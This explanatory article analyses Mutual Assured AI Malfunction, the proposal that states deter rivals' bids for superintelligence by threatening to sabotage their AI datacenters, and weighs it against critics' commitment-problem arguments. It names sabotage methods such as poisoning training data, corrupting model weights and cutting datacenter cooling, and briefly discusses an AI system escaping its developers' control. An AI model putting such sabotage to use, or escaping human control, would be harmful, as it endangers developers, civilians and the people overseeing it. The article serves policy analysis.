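# Does the ability to sabotage a rival's AI datacenters make the peace more stable or less?

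## Stability, deterrence and the physical basis of frontier AI

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed strategic situation in which states sabotage any rival's bid to dominate them through artificial intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang coined the term in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They modeled it on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being struck first. They call any attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack, whether it is covert tampering or a missile strike on a datacenter, and they argue that shared vulnerability to such attacks can keep the peace. Some critics expect this arrangement to provoke attacks, while others doubt that the threat would deter anyone. The debate uses terms from the nuclear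 strategists of around 1960, and much of it depends on how companies build and run their largest AI systems.

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

In 1961 the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, the book set three aims for arms control: avoiding a war that neither side wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war breaks out. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) credits Schelling and Halperin with the classical Cold War logic of arms control. The futurist Herman Kahn argued in those years that the United States could lower the risk of nuclear war by optimizing its own forces. Other strategists answered that steps that look prudent to one superpower can give the other a reason to build more weapons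 or to use them.

Avoiding an unwanted war depends largely on crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) explained the danger with two gunfighters in the Old West. Each can kill the other, but whoever shoots first probably survives, so each has a reason to draw, and a stronger one if he suspects the other is thinking the same way. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by drawing first. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) recounts a nuclear example from August 1978. Two Soviet missile submarines moved close to the American East Coast, and the United States raised the alert at five bomber bases, then dispersed the aircraft.

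Arms-race stability exists when neither side gains from a rapid build-up. It was missing in 1962. Early that year, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that Washington had studied a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. According to Acton, the news helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba.

Acton treats crisis stability and arms-race stability as one phenomenon on different timescales. A government that fears for its weapons can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them within months or build more of them over years, and any of these responses may alarm the other side. He also defines stability more narrowly than most writers do. He calls a crisis stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. His definition excludes attacks made for conquest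 or to stop a rival from growing stronger. This matters for AI because a government may sabotage a rival's project out of fear of the project itself, without expecting an imminent attack.

Critics such as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter have objected that states do not go to war mainly because they misjudge whether the other side will attack. Acton accepts that the main causes of war are political, but argues that once relations have broken down for other reasons, it helps if no government feels pressure to fire for fear of being too late. He also warns against judging stability by hardware alone. Cold War analysts did extensive mathematical modeling of silo hardness and missile accuracy, but they had no comparable way to model panic, bad advice or a misread signal.

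### Deterrence, retaliation and first strikes

Deterrence means discouraging an act before it happens. Hermann, writing on crisis stability between the United States and the Soviet Union, lists denial alongside reprisal as ways to do this. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act, as when each superpower threatened to destroy the other's cities in reply to a nuclear attack. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. The American Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s, a program to intercept Soviet missiles in flight, aimed at denial, although Hendrycks and colleagues note that an impermeable shield proved infeasible. A threat to wreck an AI project is mainly a threat of denial, because the bid for dominance would fail, but the loss of very expensive buildings would also be a punishment.

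Threats can coerce as well as deter. Schelling worked on both at once, and *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes a memo he wrote on nuclear strategy over Berlin, which President Kennedy read in July 1961. Demanding that a rival halt a project already under way looks more like coercion than deterrence, because the rival has to give something up in public rather than just never start.

Both kinds of threat need a red line, an act that a state says or implies will trigger its response. Kennedy drew one in October 1962, when he announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba as a Soviet attack and retaliate in full.

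Assured retaliation is the ability to inflict unacceptable damage even after absorbing a first strike. A missile submarine hidden in the open ocean provides it. Schelling argued that America's capacity to destroy Russia did not by itself deter a Russian attack, because a surprise attack would target that capacity. He estimated that 200 bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of survival. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, counts the claim that protected retaliatory weapons make war less likely among the most important ideas in Cold War strategy.

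Strategists have long relied on hardening and dispersal for that protection. Cold War militaries put missiles in concrete silos and scattered bombers over many airfields. For an AI project, hardening means burying datacenters, physically defending them or strengthening computer security, and dispersal means spreading the computing over many sites so that no single attack stops the project.

Counterforce is attack on an opponent's weapons, meant to disarm it, such as a salvo aimed at missile silos. Schelling worked out how the difficulty of such an attack grows with the size of the target force. Suppose that a state needs 100 surviving missiles to punish an attacker, and that each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying the one it aims at. If the attacker fires *k* missiles at each of *N* targets, about *N*/2^*k* survive. To bring the survivors down to 100, the attacker must therefore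 fire roughly *N* × log₂(*N*/100) missiles:

| Missiles held by the defender | Missiles the attacker must fire | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | just over 200 | 1 to 1 |
| 400 | more than 800 | 2 to 1 |
| 800 | more than 2,400 | 3 to 1 |

On these numbers, a balance between two large arsenals can be more stable than one between two small ones, and a treaty that cuts both may leave each side more exposed to attack. But Schelling thought his model was too specialized to make a strong case for arms races. In it, the attacker fires all its weapons at once and cannot see which targets have already been destroyed.

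A first strike may be pre-emptive or preventive, depending on when the attacker expects the danger to arrive. A pre-emptive attack hits an opponent that seems about to strike. Acton writes that Soviet war plans of the 1960s relied exclusively on forestalling an American attack. A preventive attack aims to stop a future threat. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, who proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to thwart its rise, and American officials who considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. They use both terms for attacks on AI projects. By the distinction above, sabotaging a system still in training is preventive, even if the government ordering it considers the threat urgent.

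### Chips, training runs and model weights

A frontier AI project is an attempt to build a model at least as good as the best that exist. Most of the money goes on computing, and according to Hendrycks and colleagues, leading companies spend far more on it than on researchers or data. The work runs on specialized chips, mainly graphics processors, which carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, a Help Net Security article on research from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, reports that a standard cabinet holds four servers with 32 processors between them. A cabinet of AI chips draws between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and any cabinet above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, so companies would have to rebuild an older datacenter before moving the equipment in. The project needs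 substations, pumps and large volumes of water as much as it needs chips.

Frontier AI also depends on staff. Researchers design the model, choose the data and decide what to try next, while engineers keep the machines running and replace failed parts.

The central event in the project is the training run, the long computation that produces a model. A model consists largely of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the software feeds the model a batch of examples, measures how far its answers fall from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for weeks or months on thousands of chips that work in step, and a fault in one chip can halt the rest. Engineers therefore save checkpoints at intervals, each containing the current weights and the other values needed to resume the run. If they save every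 hour and the power fails, they lose at most an hour of computation plus the time to restart, provided that the checkpoint and enough working chips survive.

A model's weights are a file that people can copy like any other. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk drive. A thief can take a copy and leave the original in place, and a backup in another city survives if the datacenter that trained the model is destroyed. Chips can't be copied, and replacing a large number of them takes money, factory output and time. Neither weights nor chips are of much use alone, since the weights do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable hardware.

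### The largest datacenters in 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the size of AI datacenters from satellite images, permits and company statements. As of November 2026, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the campus Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI operates in Tennessee, is next at about 946 megawatts, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

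These figures cover only the power capacity for computing hardware. Where Epoch lacks better evidence, it multiplies by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies to account for cooling and other overheads, which would bring New Carlisle to some 1,240 megawatts. About four in five of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle's computing hardware, that gives a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so the order of the top three could easily be different.

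Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that companies take the biggest sites from empty land to operation in under two years. Computing capacity has grown even faster because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI puts the largest site's computing capacity at the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s (Nvidia chips from 2022) in September 2024 and about 760,000 in May 2026. The biggest project now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that such facilities cost tens of billions of dollars each.

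Most of the AI datacenters that Epoch tracks are in the United States. Huawei's datacenter at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. But Epoch's database covers only about 44 percent of the world's AI computing, and smaller sites are harder to find.

Datacenters and AI projects do not match one to one. Epoch AI counts neighboring buildings as one datacenter if they share an owner or operator and run AI hardware; the buildings are usually within about 10 kilometers of each other. One site may train several models, run experiments and serve customers at once, and one company may work at many sites. Anthropic, for example, uses capacity at New Carlisle, both Colossus sites and several other campuses. An observer can therefore learn little from a satellite image about which model, if any, is being trained at a site.

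The image does give a location, and militaries have already acted on that kind of information. Help Net Security reports that Iran targeted two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, and that debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, with outages across the region. Iran later threatened a $30 billion Stargate datacenter in the Emirates but did not strike it.

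### Why a state might fear a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two reasons a state may fear a rival's AI project. The rival may succeed, or it may lose control of what it builds. Success would give one government superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. That government might then develop weapons that find every hidden submarine or shut down an enemy's infrastructure, leaving other states subject to its will. The quickest route to superintelligence would be an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. At that speed, the people in charge could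 cease to understand the process, and a system that escaped their control would endanger other countries as well as their own.

A government that feels this way can find the largest datacenters on a map, and it knows its rivals can find its own. That vulnerability could discourage sabotage or encourage it.

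## The case that vulnerability to sabotage stabilizes

Hendrycks and colleagues expect vulnerability to sabotage to discourage governments from starting dangerous AI projects. If a government is sure that rivals will disable its bid for superintelligence before it succeeds, it has little reason to start, and its rivals then have nothing to sabotage. The threat would therefore keep the peace mostly without being carried out.

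### Why a state would hold back

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues from two dangers in a rival's AI project, that it succeeds or that its makers lose control of it. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they think more likely. Officials in Beijing who disagree about whether American engineers are competent or reckless can still both recommend stopping an American project.

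Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Nuclear weapons might not protect Russia either. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave the example of an AI-designed missile defense good enough to blunt an enemy's retaliation. A state with such a defense could attack others without fearing a nuclear response.

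Two critics of the paper, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that any state could get that far ahead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and that most frontier companies plan to attempt it. They cite a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, that a temporary lead could become durable because AI systems can help make smarter ones. This is only evidence of what companies expect, and they may be wrong, but a government that relied on their being wrong would be risking its survival.

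The narrow gap also counts against trying to win outright. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that a crash program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which some strategists had proposed in 2024, assumed a lead that the United States could not count on. Washington could not hide such a program either, because satellites would spot the datacenter and people would notice several hundred leading researchers disappearing. Schmidt later judged that the gap was closing. In 2025 he had estimated it at one to two years, but in a 2026 talk he put China within six months of the United States, according to a transcript in Meaning in History's *AI Could Be Dangerous*, a blog post hostile to him.

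Wang had sounded different shortly before the paper came out. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that America must win "the AI War," according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The paper still urges the United States to compete hard in chip manufacturing and military AI, but it argues against a victory that would leave China defenseless.

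Rivals' fear would not deter anyone unless they could act on it, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that they can. The largest datacenters are too big and give off too much heat for companies to put them underground easily. Most AI companies guard their information too poorly to keep out a well-resourced state. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful country could block it for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses only slowly, and doing so would set back its research.

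A government considering a bid for dominance would then have to discount the prize by its chance of success. Suppose it values dominance at *V*, and the project costs *C* and has a probability *p* of finishing before a rival disables it. The bid is worth making only if *p* × *V* is greater than *C*. If the government values dominance at 50 times the cost of the project, it will go ahead at any chance of success above 2 percent. Sabotage therefore has to be close to certain to deter a bid when the prize is very large and the government stands to lose only the project. Having more than one rival makes sabotage more likely to succeed, because any one of them can stop the project. If two rivals each had an independent 90 percent chance of stopping it, *p* would fall to 1 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and a real bid would also risk a wider conflict, which would raise the chance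 of success needed to justify it.

States could hold back without giving up AI. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he does not expect companies to halt voluntarily. He expects states to shift their rivalry to other fields, such as robotics, chipmaking and drones, much as the United States and the Soviet Union kept competing after both had nuclear weapons and neither could hope for a monopoly.

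### The default and the case for preserving it

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because they think states can already disable one another's AI projects. In their view, deterrence requires no treaty, only that governments recognize this vulnerability. This account is descriptive and could be true even if the situation were bad. They also make the normative claim that states should preserve their shared vulnerability and manage it carefully, because the likely alternative is an unrestrained race.

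The descriptive claim is partly a forecast. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that Chinese officials already thought this way. Deterrence works through expectations, so a vulnerability deters nobody if neither government has thought about it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to these doubts that intelligence agencies already have a mandate to spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and that the agencies need little further justification to include datacenters.

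Some American security specialists have begun to reason similarly. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, has written a report on how the United States should respond if China is first to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human reasoning. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he proposes sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack, with bombing as the last and most dangerous option. MAIM needs each government to expect sabotage from the other, but this is one former official's advice, not government policy, and it shows a willingness to sabotage only on the American side.

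Hendrycks and colleagues want states to have the means of sabotage, and to make that known, so that states seldom have to use them. They deny that they advocate strikes on other countries' AI facilities.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible responses to a threatening project on an escalation ladder, from mild to severe. A state would start with a mild response and move to a more severe one only if the milder one failed.

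The bottom rung is espionage. Spying doesn't disable anything, but a state needs it to learn which projects are dangerous and where they are vulnerable. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that one undiscovered flaw in Slack, AI companies' internal messaging program, would let China see almost everything at the leading American developers. He added that Beijing could pressure Chinese nationals among the developers' researchers through relatives in China, but stressed that he was not accusing those researchers of spying.

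Covert sabotage is the next step up from espionage. A planted or blackmailed insider can tamper with model weights, training data or chip factories. Hackers can degrade a training run so that the model performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program. Training is vulnerable to covert attacks because even an undisturbed run can produce a poor model for reasons its engineers do not understand.

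Secrecy limits how much damage an attacker can do. A state that wants a quicker result can launch an overt cyberattack on a datacenter's cooling system or a nearby power plant. The developer then knows at once that something has stopped its work.

The next step in escalation is a kinetic attack, which means destroying the datacenter with missiles or bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary, but that some leaders would contemplate it if cyberattacks had failed, because they would consider another state's dominance or loss of control worse.

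The top rungs of the escalation ladder are broader hostilities. A state might threaten targets unrelated to AI, or escalate an existing conflict between the two countries, for example from conventional to nuclear war. By then, sabotage would have failed to contain the dispute. Most of the paper's practical advice aims to keep states on the lower rungs.

### Measures to keep the standoff stable

A government could mistake a disabled datacenter cooling system for the opening move of a war and respond accordingly. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want AI powers to clarify the escalation ladder in advance, so that each side's readiness to sabotage is common knowledge: every government knows it, and knows that the others know it. A government that has already discussed limited sabotage with its rival is more likely to recognize a limited attack when one comes. Deterrence also depends on rational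 leaders on both sides, so the paper links it to controls on chip smuggling, which would keep large stocks of AI chips away from extremists and reckless regimes.

A state with no good way into a rival's networks may have to choose between firing missiles and doing nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states expand their stock of cyberattacks to avoid that choice. Hackers could poison training data, corrupt weights, disrupt the software that copes with faulty chips, or cut off cooling and power. Many of these methods leave few signs and cause less diplomatic damage than an explosion. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the deterrent should be credible and minimally escalatory. These aims support each other, because a rival can more easily believe a threat that would do little harm to the state carrying it out.

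Building large datacenters far from cities would protect civilians from the effects of sabotage. Hendrycks draws here on the nuclear idea of city avoidance, under which the superpowers would aim at each other's military bases instead of at cities. The datacenters' power supply matters too, because an attacker who disables a plant that also serves a city cuts off residents' electricity, which makes it harder for their government not to respond. However, reducing the harm to civilians also makes sabotage easier to order.

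An attack on a remote datacenter can still harm its customers, because the same buildings may hold both a dangerous training run and the computers behind ordinary online services. After Iran attacked Amazon's Gulf datacenters in March 2026, outages spread across the region. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable uses of AI, so that fear of one training run does not lead to attacks on everything nearby. Making this distinction requires good information about what each facility is doing, and preferably physical separation between the two kinds of work.

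Espionage supplies only some of that information, and a frightened government may assume the worst about the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, as a precedent. Datacenters are harder to inspect than missile fields, because a visitor who sees enough to judge a project may also be able to copy it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a speculative remedy in which an AI system would examine code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was keeping to the agreed limits. Both governments would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the system.

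The remaining measure is a mutual understanding that states will not fortify their projects. Burying datacenters would be slow and expensive, and a rival that heard even a rumor of it could conclude that a bid for dominance had begun and that it must strike before the shelter was complete. Hendrycks and colleagues model this understanding on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers agreed to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to computer security. He told Frazier and colleagues that making AI companies secure enough to keep out a superpower's spies would take many years, cause the companies to lose much of their workforce, and leave the world less stable.

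This advice is in tension with another part of the strategy. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a plain-language summary of the paper, developers must guard model weights like classified intelligence to keep them from terrorists and other non-state groups. A company would therefore need defenses strong enough to stop a criminal gang but too weak to stop a major intelligence service. That is possible in principle, but in practice precautions against thieves also hinder foreign spies, and the paper doesn't specify how much protection a rival should tolerate before it suspects a bid for dominance.

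### Pre-emption without retaliation

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, replied to critics in September 2025 in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and his center funds. By then several critics had compared MAIM with mutual assured destruction and found that MAIM lacked reliable retaliation and a sure way to identify an attacker.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither weapons that can survive a first strike nor attribution. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, so its weapons must survive one. Under MAIM, it disables a rival's project as soon as it considers the project an imminent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development and call it pre-emption, although nuclear strategists would call most such action preventive. Attribution matters less because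 a developer who expects sabotage has a reason not to start the project, even if no one could later prove who was responsible.

That reasoning holds for deterrence by denial, where sabotage only has to make the bid fail, but it fits less well with another use of sabotage in the same essay. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that when talks have failed, a state can use early, limited attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line. A rival that mistakes the damage for a software fault will not learn that, and one that blames the wrong country may turn its anger on that country.

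Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, and his colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Jason Ross Arnold fears that sudden advances could catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but expect them in any race for superintelligence. They argue that rational governments that cannot see into each other's projects, and have agreed on no limits, would be inclined to attack early anyway. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models.

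On this view, MAIM should be judged against a race in which states do not manage the threat of sabotage. This is a strong reply to critics who compare MAIM with a peaceful world, but it depends on inspections and agreed limits that governments would still have to adopt. If they followed only the recommendation to build better cyberweapons, they would have more ways to attack and no better information about when to do so.

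Rehman and his colleagues also call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja use those words for the pursuit of total dominance and defend sabotage as self-defense. They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but they argue that norms change with circumstances and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

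### A determined rival and unclear red lines

Some governments might press on despite the threat of sabotage. Rehman and his colleagues point out that a state loses about as much by halting its program as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well take the chance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping such a state. Rivals can step up their interference gradually to show their alarm and their willingness to go further. They can also push the developer toward safer methods by reserving their harshest threats for an intelligence recursion. The developer must spend money on protection that would otherwise go to research. If it still fortifies the project and refuses to negotiate, other states learn something about its intentions and can decide on what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps."

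This defense lowers the standard that MAIM has to meet, from preventing a state's bid for superintelligence to slowing the bid and bringing it under greater suspicion. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect a state to go as far as bidding, because they doubt that any government would pursue superintelligence whatever the consequences if it foresaw such a response.

Other critics object that MAIM has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja name one, the start of an intelligence recursion. David Abecassis doubts that this line would help, because a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say it would take months to years. If it turns out to be faster, they say, better monitoring would let states agree on earlier red lines with a wider margin of safety.

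Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody has published the exact threshold, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also restrain people with loose terms such as "reasonable." But Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to respond to "AGI" would be too vague to guide anyone. They propose starting with a deliberately ambiguous line and clarifying it through continuing talks. The power grid is an encouraging precedent but an easier case, because an attacker knows when it has caused a blackout, while a company that gradually hands its research over to AI systems may not know when it has reached the line.

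### From threats to agreements

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to cooperation. Wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt if they cannot detect cheating or do anything about it. The ability to sabotage gives them a way to enforce a halt, and they have reason to open their datacenters to inspection because they want to avoid being sabotaged. States could begin by monitoring each other with their own spies and hackers, then add technical checks such as verifying the location of chips. The simplest forms of MAIM need no treaty, but the more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

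Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to be temporary. They hope that countries will grow richer from ordinary uses of AI, come to value their economic ties more and relax their rivalry. States could then jointly supervise a slow intelligence recursion, tolerating little risk and agreeing on how to share the benefits. Superintelligence would be a shared project, so no participant would have the same reason to sabotage it.

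## The case that vulnerability to sabotage invites attack

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) think that MAIM would give governments a standing reason to attack one another. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, their reply to *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks and colleagues, they argue that a state that adopts MAIM commits itself to starting a conflict whenever it believes a rival's AI is about to become too dangerous. This policy is a doctrine of preventive war, even if the first attack uses malware.

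### Striking on ambiguous evidence

Michael Mazarr later restated the group's objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, because the superpowers could safely wait in a crisis, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes its project.

The state must also decide when to strike, and Mazarr sees no obvious threshold. He expects superintelligence to come from a thousand small steps, with no clear last safe moment to act. If a government waits too long, a rival that already has superintelligence could block the attack, but striking too early starts a conflict over a project that might have come to nothing. Rehman and colleagues expect each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and to misread much of what it sees, until the two are locked in a "hair-trigger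 balance of AI terror."

If superintelligence would protect its owner from sabotage, a threatened state can escape the threat by building it first. The state then has a reason to hurry, hide its progress and skip safety tests. Rivals who expect this have a reason to attack sooner, much as Schelling's gunfighters had a reason to shoot first.

Rehman and colleagues object that the threat is also coercive, because one government claims the right to decide how far another may go with a technology that has many ordinary uses. If halting would hurt the target about as much as being sabotaged, the target will probably defy the threat, and the other government must then carry it out or back down.

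Halting does that much harm only if it means giving up frontier AI altogether. If the harshest threats applied only to an intelligence recursion, as Hendrycks and Khoja propose, a state that complied could keep its datacenters, its companies and most of the income they bring. It would still lose the prize it was racing for, but complying would harm it much less than the destruction of its industry would.

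Rehman and colleagues also doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A hollow threat can fail to deter a rival and still lead to an attack if the leaders who made it overrate their own weapons or feel bound to carry it out.

### The commitment problem

War harms both sides, so two governments that could foresee its result should prefer to agree on that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they so often fail to do so. One of his answers is the commitment problem. Two governments may both want a bargain and know each other's strength exactly, yet be unable to make it, because one of them will later have a reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it.

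The problem is acute when power is shifting. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and a declining state would like to believe it, but both know that the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The declining state may therefore attack while it still can (Political Violence at a Glance, *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*). Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that this depends on the size and speed of the shift. If the shift is large and fast enough, the declining state can foresee that the rising state is certain to want to break its promise.

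An example shows why speed matters. Suppose that two states divide benefits worth 100 a year for ten years, and that the winner of a war would take everything from then on. The declining state would have a 60 percent chance of winning today, but only a 10 percent chance from next year. Fighting now is therefore worth 600 to it, minus its losses from the war. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole 100 this year. After that, it can expect at most 10 percent of the remaining 900, because that is all it could hope to win by fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most 190, and the declining state gains by fighting now if its losses would be less than 410. The rising state would willingly promise it 60 a year for ten years to avoid the war, but would have no reason to keep that promise from the second year.

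If the declining state's chance slips only to 57 percent, waiting could be worth as much as 613, more than the state could expect from a war without losses.

If a state loses little by carrying out sabotage, even a small shift in power can be dangerous. Suppose that the declining state can keep its chance of winning a war at 60 percent by wrecking the rising state's project, and that the two go on dividing the benefits according to their chances in a war. Over the last nine years, the declining state would receive 540 instead of 513. Sabotage is therefore worth carrying out if the state loses less than 27 by it, although a war over the same shift would be foolish. Perhaps the best argument that vulnerability invites attack is that the easier a project is to disable, the smaller the feared loss of power that would justify disabling it. However, the attacker's losses include any harm from the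 rival's response, and a serious risk of retaliation could easily push them above 27.

The commitment problem applies to AI even if everyone is sincere. An American president might intend to share the benefits of superintelligence with China, but Chinese leaders would have to consider what later presidents might do with it. A promise to halt development has the same weakness, because a developer that keeps its chips, staff and saved weights can resume work whenever it likes. Better intelligence about rivals would not remove the problem, since it arises even between states that know everything about each other except what they will choose to do later.

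The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investments, such as a nuclear weapons program. Earlier theorists had mostly treated these shifts as something that happens to states, as when one economy outgrows another. If a rival can see the investment, its threat of preventive war can deter the state from making it, without a war. If the rival cannot see it, the state may be tempted to build in secret, and the rival may attack on suspicion alone. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. They also found that the more effective preventive war is, the more often states will launch it against countries that are not arming.

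Superintelligence would come from an investment of this kind, so the model partly supports each side of the dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues could be right if governments can see into each other's projects, but if they can't, better means of sabotage would make mistaken attacks more common. Most of the disagreement therefore depends on how much a government can learn about a rival's work before it has to act.

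### How far AI would shift power

Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power far enough to justify an attack. He contributed a chapter to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. In it, he challenges the premise that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could dominate the others, but he doesn't apply the commitment problem to AI.

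He argues that nuclear weapons would prevent this. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which is why North Korea is fairly safe from invasion even though it has only 7 percent of the population of the United States. AGI could overcome that protection only if it made possible a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and Fearon does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could also add decoys or cut its command systems off from outside networks. A missile shield like the one Hendrycks imagines would face similar problems, and Fearon adds that a desperate state could get around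 it by smuggling small warheads into the other country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. AGI would make a state much stronger, but the state would still have to outbid its rival. In the example above, nuclear weapons both reduce the shift and make fighting more damaging. Fearon concludes that the fear of coming second in AI does not justify frantic racing or military pre-emption. If he is right, MAIM's supporters and the leaders they worry about are both exaggerating the danger of coming second.

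His argument has limits, some of which he states. AGI might slightly improve the prospects of a first strike, and states that felt exposed would then build more weapons, at some risk to everyone. He has no answer to an AI that could manipulate enemy leaders at will, though he thinks such an AI is fanciful. He offers no considered view on AI systems that act against people's wishes, so a government may accept everything he writes about submarines and still want to stop a rival whose engineers seem likely to lose control of their system.

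Karl Mueller, who also signed the March critique, raises a different difficulty in his chapter of the same collection, which is that leaders act on their beliefs about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are right. He thinks preventive attack is the path to war most relevant to the AGI race, because a government that expects to lose might think its survival is at stake. He cites Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they faced a decisive defeat in AI.

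Retaliation in kind may not deter such a government. A state that is behind in AI might gladly lose its own industry if the leader lost a better one, which Mueller compares to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen. A low chance of success doesn't always discourage an attack either, because some methods cost so little that a government might try them anyway. MAIM's supporters see cheap, quiet methods of sabotage as one of MAIM's advantages, but Mueller thinks limited or deniable attacks are the hardest to prevent.

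He does not predict war, though. Hostility between states has always been common, but wars between them have been rare, particularly over the past 80 years. He sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well over AI unless leaders become convinced that AI has made the world much more dangerous. China might not even want to stop American progress. It could let American companies do the expensive early work, then steal or copy the results and put them to use faster. In that case, sabotage would harm China's own source of ideas.

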